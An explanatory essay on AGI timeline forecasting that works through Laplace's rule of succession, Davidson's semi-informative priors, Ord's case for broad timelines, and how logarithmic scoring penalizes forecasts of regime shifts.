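The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked on a similar problem, estimating the chance of another sunrise for someone who knows only that the sun has risen on each of N days. He treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of a sunrise, and assumed at the start that every value of that chance was equally likely. The probability of another sunrise is then (N + 1) / (N + 2), as if the observer had also seen one sunrise and one failure before the record began.

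In 2021 Tom Davidson adapted this rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI) in a long report for Open Philanthropy and a shorter summary, *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asked what someone should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and had since heard only how much effort was going into AI research and that AGI had not yet arrived. He deliberately ignored what AI systems could do when making his estimates.

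The method has four inputs.

- The first-trial probability is the chance that the first attempt succeeds. Laplace's rule sets it at one half.
- The number of virtual successes controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. Laplace's rule uses one.
- The regime start-time is the date from which failures count as evidence. Davidson mostly used 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field.
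- The trial definition determines what counts as one attempt, such as a calendar year.

If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds after n failures is

1 / (N + n/v)

With one virtual success, the chance of at least one success in the next k trials simplifies to

k / (N + n + k − 1)

There were 64 yearly failures from 1956 to the end of 2020, and the end of 2036 is 16 years later. Laplace's rule has N = 2, so the chance of success by then is 16 / (2 + 64 + 15) = 16/81, or about 20 percent. Multiplying the yearly chances of failure, 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81, and subtracting the result from one gives the same answer.

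The answer changes a great deal if the regime began in 2012, when a deep neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Then there are only eight failures, and Laplace's rule gives 16/25, or 64 percent. The table repeats the calculation for lower first-trial probabilities. The latest start date Davidson used for these calculations was 2000.

| First-trial probability | Start in 1956 | Start in 2000 | Start in 2012 |
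|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 43% | 64% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 12% | 13% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.6% |

A forecaster who sets the first-trial probability at 1/300 starts out as if there had already been 299 failures, so it makes little difference whether they then count 64 more or only eight. The choice of regime matters a lot for forecasts of share prices and interest rates, but here it matters only to forecasters who initially thought AGI would be easy to develop.

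Davidson rejected Laplace's rule because it gave a 50 percent chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91 percent within ten years. The rule's results also depend on the length of a trial, which is arbitrary. The chance within ten years rises to 99 percent if each trial lasts a month and falls to 83 percent if each lasts two years.

### Davidson's inputs and results

Davidson chose the first-trial probability by comparing AGI with four reference classes.

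| Reference class | Evidence | Implied first-trial probability | Davidson's view of its relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | 11 past examples, which took a median of 75 years | Above 1/3,000, perhaps 1/300 to 1/50 | Most informative |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Two cases, the farming and industrial revolutions | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
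| Other transformative technologies that researchers were pursuing in 2020 | About ten, of which fewer than one in 20 should arrive within a decade | Below 1/100 | Weakly informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 open conjectures solved each year | About 1/170 | Least informative |

He settled on a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100 with a central value of 1/300, which implies a 25 percent chance of AGI within the first century of research. He called all four arguments fairly weak. The first list contains only successes, which makes ambitious projects look easier than they are, so he tried to correct for that.

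Davidson also thought calendar years were a poor measure of effort, because AI research was growing unusually fast. In a second version, each trial was a 1 percent increase in the total years of work ever put into AI research. The number of American researchers in all fields had grown by 4.3 percent a year since 1930, and growth at that rate would give about 4.2 trials a year. Davidson estimated that AI research was growing by 11 percent a year, which gives about 10.5 trials. Each year of AI research therefore counted as roughly 2.5 ordinary years, so the 64 past years became 159 and the 16 future years became 40. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 40 / (300 + 159 + 39), or 8 percent, nearly double the calendar-year figure.

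In a third version, each trial was a 1 percent increase in the largest amount of computing power used to train an AI system. Davidson estimated the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 as follows.

| Trial definition | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |
| Weighted average | 1% | 8% | 18% |

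The weighted average started with 30 percent on each definition and 10 percent on the possibility that AGI can't be built. The central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2100 was 20 percent, with a range of 5 to 35 percent. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), the central forecast reaches 10 percent in about 2044.

The estimates for computing power depended on guesses about spending. In 2020 the largest training run had cost about $4.6 million. Davidson assumed that the largest run by 2036 would cost $100 million in his conservative case and $100 billion in his aggressive one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, so spending had passed the conservative figure within three years.

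### Objections to the framework

In the forum thread *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)*, one commenter defended Laplace's rule. They argued that a high starting probability was not absurd for 1956, because the Dartmouth participants had been extremely optimistic, and that the choice of time unit stops mattering once enough time has passed. For example, if AGI has not arrived by 2028, the rule gives about a 10 percent chance that it arrives by 2036, whether each trial is a day or a year. The commenter also suspected Davidson of counting the same evidence twice, since people may call AGI highly ambitious only because 65 years of effort have failed to produce it.

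Davidson replied that AGI would have looked highly ambitious in 1956 too, because it would automate nearly all work. Even the quickest dramatic advances he could find took more than 50 years on average. But he conceded that knowing about the failures might have influenced his range, in which case his first-trial probabilities were too low.

His best argument against Laplace's rule came from mixing it with a rival hypothesis. Suppose someone in 1956 gave a 20 percent chance that AGI is impossible and put 80 percent on Laplace's rule. Laplace's rule gave only a 1 in 65 chance of 64 straight failures, so by 2020 Bayes' rule would have moved more than 90 percent of the weight to "impossible", and the chance of AGI by 2036 would be below 2 percent. If the first-trial probability is 1/100 instead of 1/2, the weight on "impossible" rises only to 29 percent, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 6.3 percent.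 So the person who was less optimistic in 1956 ends up more optimistic in 2020. In a mixture, a hypothesis that makes bold predictions loses weight quickly when they fail, even if a milder version of it is right.

The assumption that every trial has the same chance of success is false, since AGI was less likely in 1957 than in 1970. Davidson tested a version in which AGI requires several independent achievements, keeping the chance of success in the first century at about 25 percent. The chance by 2036 rose from 4.2 percent with one achievement to 5.4 percent with two and 6.9 percent with a hundred, because requiring more achievements moves probability from the earliest years to later ones.

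These results assume that the forecaster has no idea how many achievements are still missing. If the forecaster knew that three independent achievements were missing after 64 years of trying, applying Laplace's rule to each would give a 0.2³, or 0.8 percent, chance of all three by 2036. Knowing this one fact about the technology would change the forecast far more than any of Davidson's adjustments to the model.

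A reader of the *Grokking* explainer went further and called the framework useless, because no event in the history of AI corresponds to a "first trial" with a sensible probability. That is a fair description of AI research, but Davidson answered such complaints by saying that the trials are only a convenient way to generate a probability distribution over dates, and that other reasonable distributions would change his results by less than a factor of two.

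Leaving out the achievements of AI was a more serious limitation, although Davidson did it on purpose and meant the result as a starting point. If 2021 to 2026 count as six more failures, the calendar-year formula with 1/300 gives 10 / (300 + 70 + 9), or 2.6 percent, for the ten years to the end of 2036. The yearly chance has fallen slightly, from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370, during six years in which AI systems improved a great deal. In this version of the model, no amount of progress short of AGI can raise the estimate. Davidson saw part of the problem. When he assumed that AGI would not arrive before the end of 2025, his central estimate for 2036 fell from 8 percent to 4.6 percent.

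### Broad timelines

Forecasters now usually pick a milestone, look at the state of AI and its trends, and publish a probability for each year. They rarely start from just the fact that AGI has not arrived.

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord reports that the average forecast for AGI on Metaculus fell from about 50 years away to about five within a five-year window. Before ChatGPT, people who called timelines short often meant 10 to 20 years, which is what many people now mean by long timelines. Forecasters still disagree widely. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in early 2025 that AI comparable to a country of geniuses would almost certainly arrive by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, had a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work.

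Ord argues that most people should spread their probabilities over a wide range of dates instead of choosing between short and long timelines. The first reason is that well-informed people disagree, so anyone with a narrow range has to assume that most equally informed people on the other side are seeing things less clearly.

Individual experts also give wide ranges. Daniel Kokotajlo, known for expecting AGI soon, thinks 2028 is the most likely year for AI to match top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. But he gives only a 27 percent chance that it will have done so by then. His median is 2030, and his 80 percent range runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. In surveys of thousands of AI researchers in 2022 and 2023, the combined forecasts' 80 percent ranges ran from years to centuries.

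Ord's median forecast is 2038, with an 80 percent range from 3 to 100 years, for AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its goals were wrong. In an August 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, he kept that median and said he could not rule out such AI within nine months.

The table gives the yearly hazard rates that these distributions imply, calculated from the chance that AI arrives in each period if it has not arrived earlier.

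| Forecast | Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Implied hazard rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, central | 2021–36 | 8% | 0.5% |
| Ord | First 5 years from 2026 | 20% | 4% |
| Ord | Next 7 years, to 2038 | 30% | 6.5% |
| Ord | Next 88 years | 40% | 2% |
| Kokotajlo | To January 2029 | 28% | 11% |
| Kokotajlo | 2029–33 | 35% | 15% |
| Kokotajlo | 2033–37 | 13% | 10% |

Ord's and Kokotajlo's forecasts both have a hazard rate that rises for a few years and then falls. It rises because of how they read AI trends. It falls, as in Davidson's formula, because a long run of years without transformative AI would suggest that it is harder than it looks. A constant rate, like the 2 percent in the earlier example, leaves out both the rise and the fall. If transformative AI would raise growth, then under Ord's distribution the median forecast of growth would move in about 2038, long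 before the 49th year.

The forecasts refer to different milestones, so some of the experts' disagreement may be about words. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside, which is easy to see from below but has no clear edge, and notes that a February 2026 article in *Nature* argued that existing systems already qualify as AGI. He also suggests mixing the 2023 distributions of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil. This is the same kind of mixture as before, with experts in place of regimes. It would protect against any one of them being badly wrong, but not against an error they share, such as trusting the same benchmarks.

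A wide range also has to extend far enough into the future. A forecaster could accept Ord's argument and still spread probabilities only over the next 15 years because most people they know do so. How quickly Metaculus forecasts moved suggests that the earlier ones were too narrow, unless the evidence since then was extraordinary.

Ord's range implies about a one in five chance of transformative AI within five years. He concludes that a project that takes five years to pay off, such as writing a book, keeps about 80 percent of the value it would otherwise have. He thinks governments should do more to prepare for an early arrival, and that people already working on AI risk may be neglecting slower projects. He also warns officials against using the uncertainty to pick whichever date suits them, just as a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year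 can't plan as if it won't.

### What each error costs

A scoring rule shows how much a forecaster loses by giving a shift too little or too much probability. The logarithmic score uses the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. With the sign reversed it becomes a penalty:

penalty = −ln(probability given to the outcome)

Under the logarithmic scoring rule, the penalty ranges from zero for a forecaster who was certain of the right outcome to infinity for one who gave zero probability to what happened. A pure reversion forecast that gives zero probability to a shift in the mean risks an infinite penalty.

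Suppose one forecaster gives a shift a 20 percent chance and another gives it 2 percent. If the shift comes, their penalties are 1.61 and 3.91, a difference of 2.30. If it does not, their penalties are 0.22 and 0.02, a difference of 0.20. When the true chance is q, the 20 percent forecast does better on average if

2.30 × q > 0.20 × (1 − q)

which holds when q is above about 8 percent. The next table adds a forecaster who says 8 percent and gives average penalties, so lower is better.

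| True chance of a shift | Forecast of 2% | Forecast of 8% | Forecast of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 8% | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| 14% | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.50 |

The forecaster who says 8 percent never scores much worse than the best of the three. The break-even point depends on the scoring rule. Under squared error, which the forecasting tournaments used, it is 11 percent, halfway between the two forecasts, because squared error penalizes a confident mistake less severely.

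The hazard rate determines how far ahead a forecaster must look before 20 percent is a better growth forecast than 2 percent. If the hazard rate is 2 percent a year, the cumulative chance of a shift passes the 8 percent threshold in the fifth year. If it is 0.5 percent, the low end of Philippon's estimate for breaks in productivity growth, the chance passes the threshold in the 17th year. For next year's growth, 2 percent is the better forecast at either rate.

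Repeated false alarms can also add up to a large penalty. Suppose only one of 20 series shifts. A forecaster who gives each series a 20 percent chance of shifting receives a total penalty of 1.61 + 19 × 0.22 = 5.8, while one who gives each a 2 percent chance receives 4.3. If two of the 20 shift, the totals are 7.2 and 8.2, so the 20 percent forecast does better.

The log score penalizes misplaced confidence that a mean has moved as heavily as misplaced confidence that it has not. A forecaster who is 98 percent sure of a shift gets a penalty of 3.91 if none has happened, the same as one who gave a real shift 2 percent. Jeremy Grantham announced a lasting change in commodity prices in 2011, which was mostly wrong, and one in share valuations in 2017, which has held up so far. Someone 90 percent sure both times would have been penalized 2.30 for the first and 0.11 for the second, a total of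 2.41, compared with 1.39 for someone who said 50 percent both times.

The same score can grade a forecast of how large the change will be. Suppose that without a shift, average growth over some future period would follow a bell curve centered on 2 percent, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The table compares three forecasts. The first allows no shift. The other two give a shift a 14 percent chance, but one centers growth after a shift on 15 percent, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the other centers it on 6 percent, with a standard deviation of 4 points. Because growth can take any value, the penalty uses the height of the forecast's curve at the actual growth rate.

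| Growth turns out to be | No shift allowed | Shift to about 15% | Shift to a wide range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5% | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| 10% | 32.9 | 15.4 | 4.8 |
| 15% | 85.4 | 2.9 | 6.8 |

The forecaster with one precise idea of the new regime does best if growth is 15 percent. If growth rises to 5 percent, that forecaster does slightly worse than the one who ruled out any shift, despite correctly saying that a shift might come. If growth stays at 2 percent, the forecaster with the wide range gets a penalty about 0.1 larger than the one who ruled out a shift. In the other three cases, the wide-range forecaster's penalty is at most 7.
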